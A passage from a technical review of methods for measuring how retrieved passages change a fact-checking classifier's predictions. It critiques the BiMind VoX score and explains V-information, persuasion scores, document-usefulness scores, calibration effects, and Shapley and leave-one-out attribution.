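They also report a rank correlation of 0.23 between VoX and the gain in probability on each input. With two labels, a rise in the true class's margin always raises that class's probability, by an amount that depends on the starting point. Even a margin score would therefore not correlate perfectly with the gain. Still, 0.23 is low for a score that they interpret as a change in confidence. They give a p-value below 0.001 as support for its diagnostic validity. This p-value is good evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but a developer sorting individual inputs by VoX needs a strong correlation.

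VoX had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the change in confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.23 unless confidence here means something other than the true label's probability, perhaps the predicted label's. The correlation with the change in entropy was 0.02. Zhang and colleagues call this weak but still conclude that higher VoX goes with reduced uncertainty, which a correlation so close to zero doesn't support.

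### What separate heads add to the score

Some difficulties come from the architecture and would remain if log-probabilities replaced logits. Each head has its own weights, so the score mixes the effect of the neighbours with a difference between two output layers. If the neighbours had no effect on some input, so that $h_E = h$, the score should be zero, but the two heads would usually return different logits. This is probably a smaller problem than it would be with two separately trained models, because BiMind's heads share an encoder.

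A cleaner comparison would run the knowledge head twice, once with the neighbours and once without. The run without neighbours is usually an artificial baseline, because the head never saw such inputs in training. It would be less artificial for BiMind if the model's knowledge dropout removes the neighbours from some training inputs. Zhang and colleagues list this dropout, at a rate of 0.3, among BiMind's safeguards against bad retrieval.

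The agreement term trains the content head to match predictions made with the neighbours, so some of what the knowledge head learns may pass into the prediction that stands for "without knowledge". The measured difference would then understate how much the neighbours contributed. Removing the term would make the comparison fairer but, at least on ReCOVery, would make the classifier less accurate. Because the term acts on probabilities, it also doesn't limit the common shift, so the two heads could give identical probabilities on every input while VoX remained far from zero.

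Like any true-label score, VoX can help to audit a labelled test set but not to explain the verdict on a new post.

The verdict that users see comes from the fused logits. Subtracting the content head's logit for the true class from the fused one gives

$$z_F[y] - z_0[y] = (1-g)\,\text{VoX}.$$

How much of VoX reaches the final output therefore depends on the gate. In the main results, the gate's mean value was 0.03 on MM COVID, 0.04 on ReCOVery, 0.19 on LIAR and 0.22 on MC Fake, and it never exceeded 0.7. At these mean values, nearly all of the shift reaches the final logits on the two COVID datasets, and most of it does on the other two.

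An appendix reports very different gate values, from 0.8 to 0.9 in easy cases, where the content head dominates, and from 0.4 to 0.6 in ambiguous cases. At a gate value of 0.85, only 15% of VoX would reach the fused logits. The appendix figures for cases that knowledge helped or hurt don't match the other tables either. Different versions of the model might explain both mismatches, but as the figures stand, combining a gate value from the appendix with a VoX value from the main results isn't justified.

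The gate's values on LIAR are another reason not to treat it as a measure of whether the knowledge is useful. The gate stayed below 0.3 for every claim, heavily favouring the knowledge head, yet the fused model was less accurate than the content head alone. In a separate test with irrelevant knowledge, the gate rejected none of it, although the fused prediction was still correct in 68.6% of those cases.

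### When the neighbours help, and whether their content matters

Zhang and colleagues looked for dataset properties that might explain when knowledge helps. They measured how similar the retrieved texts were to the inputs, how much vocabulary the two shared, and how readable the retrieved texts were in cases where knowledge helped.

| Dataset | Mean VoX | Mean similarity of neighbours | Shared vocabulary | Flesch Reading Ease |
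|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM COVID | +0.97 | 0.687 | 75.60% | 31.68 |
| ReCOVery | +0.47 | 0.757 | 81.68% | −585.00 |
| LIAR | +0.07 | 0.608 | 76.55% | 37.94 |
| MC Fake | −0.08 | 0.775 | 79.91% | −280.47 |

The results show no sign that closer neighbours help more, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. LIAR has the least similar neighbours, and they conclude that weak retrieval limits what knowledge can do there. But MC Fake has the most similar neighbours and the lowest VoX, while MM COVID has the highest VoX with only moderate similarity. In their test with irrelevant knowledge, the fused model recovered the correct label in 76.9% of cases with neighbours of medium similarity and 66.7% of those with high similarity.

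For the two article datasets, they blame linguistic complexity, citing the very low readability scores. Flesch Reading Ease usually falls between 0 and 100 and drops by about one point for each additional word in the average sentence. With words of ordinary length, a score of −585 would require sentences of more than 600 words, and −280 would require well over 300. Articles average about 500 words in ReCOVery and 300 in MC Fake. Most likely, the software counted each article as a single sentence, perhaps because the text had lost its punctuation. If so, the scores reflect the length of the articles and barely measure how dense the writing is.

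Changing the knowledge base BiMind retrieves from barely affected its accuracy on ReCOVery. Zhang and colleagues tested it with different knowledge bases and obtained accuracies of 90.15%, 90.64% and 90.15%, a difference of at most one article in a test set of 203. They take this stability as evidence against leakage, in which near-copies of test articles among the stored training texts give away the answer.

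There was reason to check for leakage, because the nearest stored text to a ReCOVery article had an average similarity of 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the paper's threshold for treating two texts as duplicates was 0.85. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the articles had a neighbour above that threshold. Changing the knowledge base did not reduce accuracy, as it should have if leakage had driven the results.

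But accuracy would also stay the same if the content of the neighbours hardly mattered. The knowledge head might benefit from having extra parameters, or from any vector that varies with the input. VoX would then measure the benefit of a second pathway through the model rather than the value of the retrieved texts. The three accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show that the predictions stayed the same, since two runs that each get 183 articles right may get different ones right. Comparing the predictions and a shift-free version of VoX article by article across the three knowledge bases would be more informative.

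Results with other text encoders also cast doubt on how much the neighbours add. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt BiMind around three pretrained language models and averaged ten runs for each. The table gives the knowledge head's accuracy minus the content head's, in percentage points. The first row is the version that produced the VoX results.

| Version | ReCOVery | MM COVID | LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
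| Version used for VoX | +1.97 | +8.75 | −2.20 |
| RoBERTa | +3.25 | +2.62 | +0.70 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | +4.34 | +1.59 | +2.30 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.09 | +0.11 | −0.56 |

The neighbours made almost no difference to average accuracy with LLaMA-7B, the largest and most accurate of these encoders. Their effect on LIAR was negative for two versions and positive for the other two, so the dataset's retrieval quality alone can't explain the harm. A dataset's mean VoX describes how one model uses the neighbours, and its sign may change with a different encoder.

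The pattern may arise because the average of a text's three nearest neighbours usually lies close to the text's own embedding. BiMind's knowledge head may therefore gain mainly from receiving an approximate SentenceTransformer encoding of the input, which would help a weak text encoder most and add little to LLaMA-7B. A text's position in this embedding space is informative: a plain nearest-neighbour classifier using the five closest texts reached 83.74% on ReCOVery, where about 68% of articles belong to the larger class. However, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are also pretrained, and their knowledge heads still gained three to four points on that dataset. A direct test would replace the neighbours' average with the input's own SentenceTransformer embedding. If the knowledge head did as well, little of the gain would come from retrieval.

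## Measuring the shift as information gained

Log-probabilities are not affected by the common shift that distorts VoX. With base-2 logarithms, the contribution score is also measured in bits. Knowledge that doubles the probability of the correct label contributes one bit, and knowledge that halves it contributes minus one. In the bridge example, the passages contribute $\log_2(0.80/0.30)$, or about 1.42 bits.

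This is Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's information difference. Later researchers developed a theory that it measures how much better a given kind of model can predict the label when it has the retrieved knowledge.

### Information that a model can use

Mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes unlimited computing power. Encrypting a text doesn't change its mutual information with the label, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it makes the label much harder for a real classifier to predict. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) use this example in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* to argue for V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, can use. A passage might settle a claim but contain almost no usable information for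 a fact-checker that never learned the passage's language.

The family might be every model that fine-tuning BERT can produce. To score single instances, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune two members of it. One, $g'$, learns to predict the label from the input. The other, $g$, gets an empty string in place of every input, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is

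$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

and its average over held-out data estimates the V-information.

This first form measures what the whole input contributes. For retrieved knowledge $k$, the baseline should already include the input, which gives the conditional form:

$$\text{PVI}(k \to y \mid x) = \log_2 p(y \mid x, k) - \log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

The first probability comes from a model trained on inputs with their retrieved knowledge, and the second from a model trained on inputs alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the averaged version, which Hewitt and others had proposed, to social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A list of 50 potentially offensive words carried 0.490 bits about the label. Given the post's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), they still added 0.482 bits, so almost none of their predictive value came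 from the sentiment they express.

The two forms can be added. Suppose "supported" and "refuted" are equally common in the bridge example. The wording of the claim lowers the probability of "refuted" from 0.50 to 0.30, a contribution of −0.74 bits. The passages then raise it to 0.80, a contribution of 1.42 bits. The total is 0.68 bits, the same as the gain from 0.50 to 0.80. A developer can therefore separate what the passages contributed from what the classifier got from the claim.

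Measuring in bits also allows comparisons across datasets. When the inputs are unrelated to the labels, a classifier can still reach an accuracy equal to the share of the most common label. That share may be 50% in one dataset and 80% in another, but the V-information is zero in both. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT's predictions began to be wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits on three datasets, even though two have three labels and the other has two.

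A low score can still mean either that the passages were weak evidence or that the classifier needed little information, because it can't gain more bits than it lacks. In the bridge example, it lacked 1.74 bits and the passages supplied 1.42. If it had already been almost sure of the correct label, even decisive passages would have scored close to zero, whereas the weight of evidence has no such limit.

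### Why a gain can be negative

V-information, the average PVI across instances, is never negative because the model family must include models that ignore the knowledge. The best model with the knowledge therefore does at least as well on average as the best one without it. The PVI of a single instance can still be negative, because the model with the knowledge can do worse on particular inputs.

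Suppose a classifier gives each of two labels a probability of 0.50 without passages, and the passages point to the correct label for nine claims in ten. With no other clue, the model does best by giving the label they favour a probability of 0.90. It then gains 0.85 bits on each of the nine claims and loses 2.32 bits on the tenth, for an average gain of 0.53 bits. Giving that label a lower probability would reduce the loss on the tenth claim but also lower the average gain, so the loss isn't a fault in the model.

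A negative score may also come from a wrong label in the dataset. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed." had one of the lowest PVIs, −3.51 bits. The dataset labels it ungrammatical, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "chew" can be used without an object. A developer should check the label before blaming the retrieved passages for a large negative score.

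### What follows from fitting two models

PVI compares the best model with the knowledge to the best model without it, so it requires two rounds of training. The model without knowledge is trained on the input alone, so an empty evidence field doesn't distort its predictions. It may also have learned to extract cues from the input that were unnecessary for a model trained with passages. The conditional score then measures what the passages add beyond everything the model family can learn from the input.

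A user of a deployed fact-checker wants to know how that model would behave without its retrieved passages. PVI doesn't quite measure this, because it uses a different model for the case without knowledge, and the deployed one might behave quite differently if its passages were missing. The score also depends on the training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "That was great!", which would have a different PVI in a set of film reviews than in a set of restaurant reviews.

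Training noise affects PVI, as it affects any comparison of two trained models. For BERT on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, PVIs from four random seeds had correlations above 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset, where the inputs contain less usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the correlation to approach zero when there is no usable information. Scores for individual inputs are therefore least reliable when retrieval adds little on average.

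Ethayarajh and colleagues used a single model to score individual words, because training a new model for each word would have been impractical. They deleted the word from the input and measured the drop in log-probability. This shortcut also works for passages, but it reintroduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### Scoring written rationales

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) applied the conditional form to extra text in *REV*, which scores free-text rationales, the explanations that people or models write to justify a label. A rationale can support its label and still be empty. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" only restates them. Chen and colleagues call such a sentence a vacuous rationale, $b$, and use it as the baseline for the real rationale $r$:

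$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

Both evaluators, $g$ and $g'$, are T5 language models fine-tuned on human-written rationales and correct labels. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, human rationales averaged 0.79, while rationales that a model wrote after choosing its own answer averaged 0.58. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, human rationales averaged only 0.08, probably because most of them follow a template such as "A implies B".

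The scores agreed fairly well with human judgement. On 230 ECQA examples, crowdworkers ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as REV did, while two older measures based on accuracy reversed the bottom two. In about 80% of cases among 250 rationales written by GPT-3, a positive REV score matched the crowdworkers' view of whether the rationale supported the label.

REV scores a rationale against the label paired with it, so a rationale for a wrong answer can still score well. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model, wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. For both models, the scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers.

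The evaluators in this experiment were T5 models, not the models that wrote the reasoning. REV therefore measures how informative a text is to T5, and GPT-3 could have reached its answer in a way that its written reasoning doesn't describe. Using specially trained evaluators to score retrieved passages would have the same limitation, because a score could show that a passage contains useful information even if the deployed classifier ignored it.

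### Measuring a shift without the true label

For a new claim, nobody knows which label's probability should have risen. One alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which BiMind's training uses to pull its two heads together. It takes each label's change in log-probability and averages the changes, weighting each label by its probability with the knowledge. For the bridge example this gives

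$$0.80 \log_2 \frac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.20 \log_2 \frac{0.20}{0.70} \approx 0.77 \text{ bits}.$$

This is the gain that the classifier's own probabilities imply. If "refuted" is correct, the actual gain is 1.42 bits, and if "supported" is correct, it is −1.81 bits. The classifier assigns these cases probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the expected gain is 0.77 bits. Reversing the comparison, to measure the probabilities without knowledge relative to those with it, gives 0.84 bits.

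The divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of a shift but not its direction. Passages that move the probability of "refuted" from 0.50 to 0.80 score 0.28 bits, as do passages that move it to 0.20. With three or more labels, the divergence can be large even if the correct label's probability stays the same, because probability may move between wrong labels.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) built two scores on this divergence in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. The persuasion score belongs to a context $c$, a sentence placed before a question $q$ about some entity, such as a person or country. It is the divergence of the model's answer probabilities given the context from those given only the question:

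$$\psi(c, q) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid c, q) \,\|\, p(A \mid q)\big).$$

A question's susceptibility score is its average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by each context's probability. This score equals the mutual information between context and answer because Du and colleagues define $p(A \mid q)$ as the average of the answer probabilities over all contexts. If the baseline were an empty context instead, the average divergence would also include the distance between the empty-context answer probabilities and that average.

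Du and colleagues tested the scores on 122 kinds of facts from YAGO, a knowledge graph. For each kind, they took 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, and wrote 600 contexts that stated an answer plainly, stated it with emphasis ("Definitely, ...") or denied it. Each question had two open versions and two yes-or-no versions. They used six Pythia models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, to approximate the probabilities from only the first token of the answer.

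They expected contexts to move a model less when it had already learned about the entity in training. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of facts when the questions were open, and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. The smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The pattern was clearer among the highest scores, which very familiar entities seldom reached, while unfamiliar entities had both high and low susceptibility.

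Familiarity may not be the best predictor of persuasion. Augenstein describes an experiment that used an adapted persuasion score to compare facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. False contexts moved models more easily on the unchanging facts, and a fact's changeability predicted persuasion more consistently than its popularity did.

The persuasion score works less well with yes-or-no questions, which are closer to labelling a claim than open questions are. Du and colleagues tested whether contexts that made the model adopt their answer scored higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. The scores were significantly higher for 59% of the kinds of facts with open questions, but only 34% with yes-or-no questions. The researchers suspect that words such as "definitely" push models towards "yes" regardless of the facts. Another possible reason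 is that the score ignores the direction of a change, so a context that strengthens the model's original answer can score as high as one that overturns it.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) captures the direction of the shift again with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer the context brings the model's probabilities to a chosen target. The basic form is the change in the target's probability, which is 0.50 for "refuted" in the bridge example. A second form, for ordered labels, gives partial credit for moving to a neighbouring label. The score doesn't require the true label, because the target can be the predicted one.

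In one test of the second form, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rated 785 sentences on social issues from British party manifestos on a five-point left-to-right scale. The context was a detailed definition of the scale, and the target was the experts' rating. The average score was close to zero, at 0.011, but the standard deviation was about 0.31. The definition evidently moved many ratings a long way, some towards the experts' ratings and some away from them.

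### Two measures of a document's usefulness

Two methods from 2025 score retrieved documents by how much they raise a language model's confidence in the correct answer. Both scores are differences between probabilities, so neither is measured in bits, although the methods' names suggest information theory.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed *SePer* for free-text answers, where many wordings can express the same answer. They sample ten answers from the model, group those with the same meaning using a second model trained to judge entailment, and add up the probability of those that match the reference answer $a^*$. They do this with and without the retrieved material $\mathcal{D}$:

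$$\Delta\text{SePer} = P(a^* \mid q, \mathcal{D}) - P(a^* \mid q).$$

A classifier with fixed labels doesn't need the sampling or grouping, because its output already contains the probability of each label.

Dai and colleagues compared SePer with human annotations of which passages answer a question, after removing questions that the model could answer unaided. With Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.77 on the Natural Questions dataset, 0.53 on MS MARCO and 0.91 on SQuAD. The change in ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, had correlations of 0.69, 0.44 and 0.81. On four datasets whose questions need several passages, SePer's correlations were between 0.46 and 0.66. These are harder to interpret because Dai and colleagues assumed that all the passages needed for a question are equally useful.

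They also try to prove that an irrelevant passage has zero usefulness, but they assume in the proof that such a passage leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Yet they note in their introduction that a long irrelevant document can make a model perform worse, so in practice an irrelevant passage may well get a negative score.

In *InfoGain-RAG* (2025), researchers at Kuaishou Technology and Peking University define the Document Information Gain (DIG) of a document $d$ in the same way:

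$$\text{DIG}(d \mid x) = p_\phi(y \mid x, d) - p_\phi(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_\phi$ is a confidence score built from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, by smoothing them over neighbouring tokens and giving extra weight to the first three. The result is no longer a true probability. For a one-token label that the smoothing left unchanged, the paper's settings would raise the probability to the power 0.48, and the bridge example would score 0.34 instead of 0.50.

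They used Qwen2.5-7B to compute DIG for documents retrieved for 110,000 trivia questions. About 70,000 documents scored above 0.5 and 150,000 below −0.2, while 1.2 million scored between −0.05 and 0.05. Most documents barely changed the model's confidence in the correct answer, either because they were uninformative or because they contained information the model already had.

Computing DIG requires the correct answer, so the researchers trained a small model to predict from the question and document whether DIG would be high, and used it to choose which documents to pass on. On FM2, a fact-verification dataset, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 73.6% with ordinary retrieval to 83.4%, the largest rise among the 18 models they tested. A general-purpose ranking model reached 80.4%, achieving roughly two-thirds of the improvement without DIG. These results support using DIG to train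 filters but provide little evidence of its accuracy on any one document. The researchers also acknowledge that DIG can't detect factual errors in a document. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) also selects documents by how much they help the model generate an answer instead of by relevance alone.

### What a gain in bits assumes about calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that labels it gives a probability of 0.80 are correct 80% of the time. Scores in bits depend heavily on calibration. Suppose a classifier handles 100 claims like the bridge claim. For each claim, the passages favour a label that had a probability of 0.30 without them, and the favoured label is correct for 80 of the 100 claims. A calibrated classifier would raise the label's probability to 0.80, and an overconfident one might raise it to 0.99.

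| Probability with passages | Average gain (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Average change in the correct label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.64 | 0.41 |

The passages and the predicted labels are the same in both rows. Overconfidence cuts the average gain by four-fifths, because each of the 20 wrong predictions now loses 6.13 bits instead of 1.81. But it more than doubles the divergence, which equals the average gain only when the classifier is calibrated. It also increases the average difference of probabilities, which SePer and DIG are based on, so passages can look more useful under those measures just because the model became overconfident.

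Overconfidence of this kind can arise in ordinary training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the training data), the V-information estimated on test data was lowest at the end, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The passages will appear to contribute less than they do if the model with knowledge overfits more than the model without it, and more than they do if it overfits less.

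A common remedy is to divide each model's logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. In the example, dividing by about 3.3 would bring 0.99 back to 0.80 and restore the average gain to 0.77 bits without changing any predicted labels. Both models need this correction before a researcher subtracts one log-probability from the other.

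## Dividing the credit among retrieved passages

The measures so far treat all the retrieved material as one block. In the bridge example, they show that three passages together raised the probability of "refuted" by 0.50. A reader checking the verdict also needs to know which of the three to open. If the verdict is wrong, a developer needs to know which passage caused the error and whether someone planted it.

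The retriever's ranking is a poor guide to how much each passage influences the output. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, gave language models ten retrieved documents per question and estimated each one's influence on the answer. The retriever's first-ranked document was not among the three most influential in 16% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the models and the dataset.

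Looking for the passage that best supports the verdict can also miss the passage that caused it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a model can misread a passage and state something false. The misread passage caused that statement, even though no passage supports it.

### Deleting one passage at a time

Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the label when the classifier receives only the passages in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the full set. The leave-one-out score of passage $i$ is

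$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

For $n$ passages this takes $n+1$ runs of the classifier. Chan and colleagues used the same idea to score parts of a knowledge graph.

In the bridge example, deleting A or B alone doesn't change the probability because they duplicate each other, and neither does deleting C, which is irrelevant. All three passages score zero, although together they changed the probability by 0.50.

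Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, describe this as under-crediting redundant support. The zeros correctly show that the verdict would stand if the publisher of A withdrew it, but they mislead a reader who takes them to mean that A had no influence, or that A and C are equally irrelevant. Duplicates are likely in practice because a retriever selects passages for their similarity to the same claim.

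### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, gives duplicates a share of the credit. It averages the change that a passage causes on arrival over all the orders in which the passages could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

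where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of passages that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Three passages can be added in six orders. In the three orders where A comes before B, A raises the probability by 0.50 and B adds nothing. In the other three, B raises it by 0.50 and A adds nothing. The average contributions are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

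- The scores add up to the total shift (efficiency).
- Two passages that would have the same effect in every combination get the same score (symmetry).
- A passage that never changes the output scores zero (null player).
- If the output is the sum of two quantities, each passage's score is the sum of its scores for the two (additivity).

Leave-one-out has the last three properties but not efficiency, which is why its scores could all be zero when the total was 0.50.

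Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every subset of the passages, and $n$ passages have $2^n$ subsets. That means 8 runs for three passages, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. The fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues built gives its classifier at most eight passages, so exact values would take up to 256 runs per claim. A developer could do that many runs when auditing a few disputed verdicts, but probably not for every claim a busy service handles.

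### Passages that matter only together

Suppose instead that the classifier receives two other passages about the bridge. Passage D reports that the bridge opened in the same year as the railway station, and passage E reports that the station opened in 1934. Neither passage alone changes the probability of "refuted", but together they raise it from 0.30 to 0.80. The table compares this pair with A and B. "Alone" is the rise in probability when the classifier receives only that passage.

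| Pair | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, which duplicate each other | 0.50 each | 0 each | 0.25 each |
| D and E, which work only together | 0 each | 0.50 each | 0.25 each |

Leave-one-out now gives 1.00 in total, twice the actual shift, because removing either passage eliminates the whole effect. The Shapley values add up to the actual shift for both pairs, but they are 0.25 for each passage in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them whether one passage would have been enough or both were essential.

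The interaction between two passages shows the difference:

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

It is −0.50 for A and B, whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and +0.50 for D and E. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) applies a related measure, with the opposite sign convention, to whole retrieval methods to find which duplicate each other and which provide information that emerges only when they are combined.

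A quicker check is to report the "alone" and leave-one-out scores side by side, which takes 18 runs for eight passages instead of 256. A passage that has a large effect alone but a leave-one-out score of zero probably has a duplicate in the set. If the pattern is reversed, the passage probably depends on another one.

### Cutting the number of runs

ContextCite, proposed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates scores from a small random sample of subsets. It usually scores sentences instead of whole passages. For each subset, it keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability and records how likely the model is to produce its original response from what remains. It converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear model to them, in which each sentence's weight is its score.

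The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This suits the data, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually matter to a given statement. In one example, 32 samples were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The researchers judge the scores by how far the response's log-probability falls when the highest-scoring sentences are removed, and by how well the scores predict the effects of other random deletions.

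A linear model can't represent duplicates or passages that work only together. If we fit one without the LASSO penalty to all four subsets of A and B, each passage gets a weight of 1.12, half of the total shift in log-odds. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.87 with both passages and 0.43 with neither, while the true values are 0.80 and 0.30. Errors like these are a sign that the passages interact.

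Heavy duplication is a bigger problem. If ten passages all gave the opening year, a random sample would omit all ten only about once in 1,024 draws. Thirty-two samples would most likely include no such case, so ContextCite would give all ten passages a score near zero, as leave-one-out does. KernelSHAP, an older method that also fits a linear model, avoids this by giving more weight to nearly empty and nearly full subsets, and by requiring the model to match the outputs with no passages and with all passages exactly. With enough samples, the model's coefficients approach the Shapley values.

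AttriBoT keeps leave-one-out as the target and makes it cheaper. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several techniques, which together made the calculation more than 300 times faster in some settings:

- **Caching.** A language model that reads from left to right processes the text before a deleted passage in the same way as before. Reusing that work saves about half the computation without changing the scores or the number of runs.
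- **Scoring in stages.** AttriBoT first deletes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects and then scores only their sentences. If it keeps two paragraphs out of ten, it never has to score the sentences in the other eight.
- **Smaller models.** A model with 8 billion parameters can stand in for one with 70 billion from the same family, which makes each run cheaper. It can also discard unimportant passages before the large model scores the rest.

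Scoring in stages is reliable only when the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' separate effects. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several documents, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The approximation fails for duplicates such as A and B. If they were sentences in the same paragraph, deleting the paragraph would lower the probability by 0.50, but their separate scores would add up to 0. If they were in different paragraphs, neither paragraph would appear to matter. If AttriBoT then kept A's paragraph and dropped B's, A's score would rise from 0 to 0.50 because its duplicate was gone.

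In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the number of pieces. They make deletion gradual by giving each piece of text a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully suppressed), which controls how much attention the model can pay to it. The output is then a smooth function $\phi(w)$ of the weights, and they use a Taylor series around the full prompt to approximate the effect of suppressing each piece completely.

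One backward pass through the model gives the first-order term for every piece at once. The higher-order terms would be too expensive to calculate exactly, so the method changes all the weights together in random directions and measures how the gradient responds. Each of these measurements, or sketches, contains information about every piece, and averaging several of them separates the individual effects. The method calculates the few pieces with the noisiest estimates directly. To keep every error within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

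$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, whether the prompt has a hundred pieces or a hundred thousand. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. The evidence for this is still thin. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt of 12 short texts on a model with 1 billion parameters. They directly calculated the score of the only text that contained the answer and sketched the scores of the other eleven, which were irrelevant. The higher-order terms did shrink, but the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 texts in turn might have been faster. Sketching is unnecessary for a classifier with eight passages, but it might be useful for one that scores every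 word of a long document. Like leave-one-out, sketching would give the duplicates A and B scores of zero, even if its estimates were perfect.

### How close approximations come to exact values

The simplest way to approximate a Shapley value is to sample some of the orders and average the passage's effects across them. In the bridge example, each random order credits A with either 0.50 or 0, so an average over 100 orders would have a standard error of 0.025. Pairing each order with its reverse removes this error, because A comes before B in exactly one order of each pair. With real passages, the errors rarely cancel completely, but pairing usually reduces them.

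Randl and colleagues tested a similar pairing on 200 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. They used five documents per question, so computing exact values took only 32 runs. Their version of KernelSHAP pairs each subset with its complement, fits the linear model to many samples of the same runs and averages the results. It came significantly closer to the exact values than ordinary KernelSHAP did with the same number of runs. For larger sets they allow ten runs per document, so ten documents take 100 runs instead of the 1,024 needed for exact values.

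In the same study, methods based on Shapley values reflected the effects of deleting documents much better than ContextCite did. Randl and colleagues attribute the difference to ContextCite scoring the response as a whole, while their method scores each word or word fragment separately. A classifier produces only one label, so this advantage would probably disappear.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2026) also compared approximations with exact values in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, especially for documents that overlap or depend on each other. Patel and colleagues report that KernelSHAP was the most accurate and efficient Shapley-based method in that comparison.

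Patel and colleagues ran their own comparison on 295 questions, each with six candidate sources that two annotators had marked as relevant or not. They computed exact Shapley values, using answer quality as $v(S)$. For each of the 64 subsets of sources, a language model wrote an answer and another model graded it. The grading was unreliable. Two answers that people would consider equivalent received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0, so the Shapley values are exact only in that they cover every subset. Explaining a classifier doesn't require a grader, because the label's probability can serve as $v(S)$.

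### Credit without rerunning the model: MaxShapley and TokenShapley

Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to pay publishers whose pages contribute to an AI search engine's answers. It never reruns the search model. Instead, a language model splits the finished answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. A set of sources is worth as much, on each point, as its best single source:

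$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{i,j},$$

where $v_{i,j}$ is source $i$'s rating on point $j$ and $w_j$ is the point's weight.

This choice makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose two sources have ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 on the only key point. Both provide the first 0.6, so each gets a credit of 0.3. Only the stronger source provides the remaining 0.3, so its total credit is 0.6. For any number of sources, sorting the ratings is enough to divide the credit this way.

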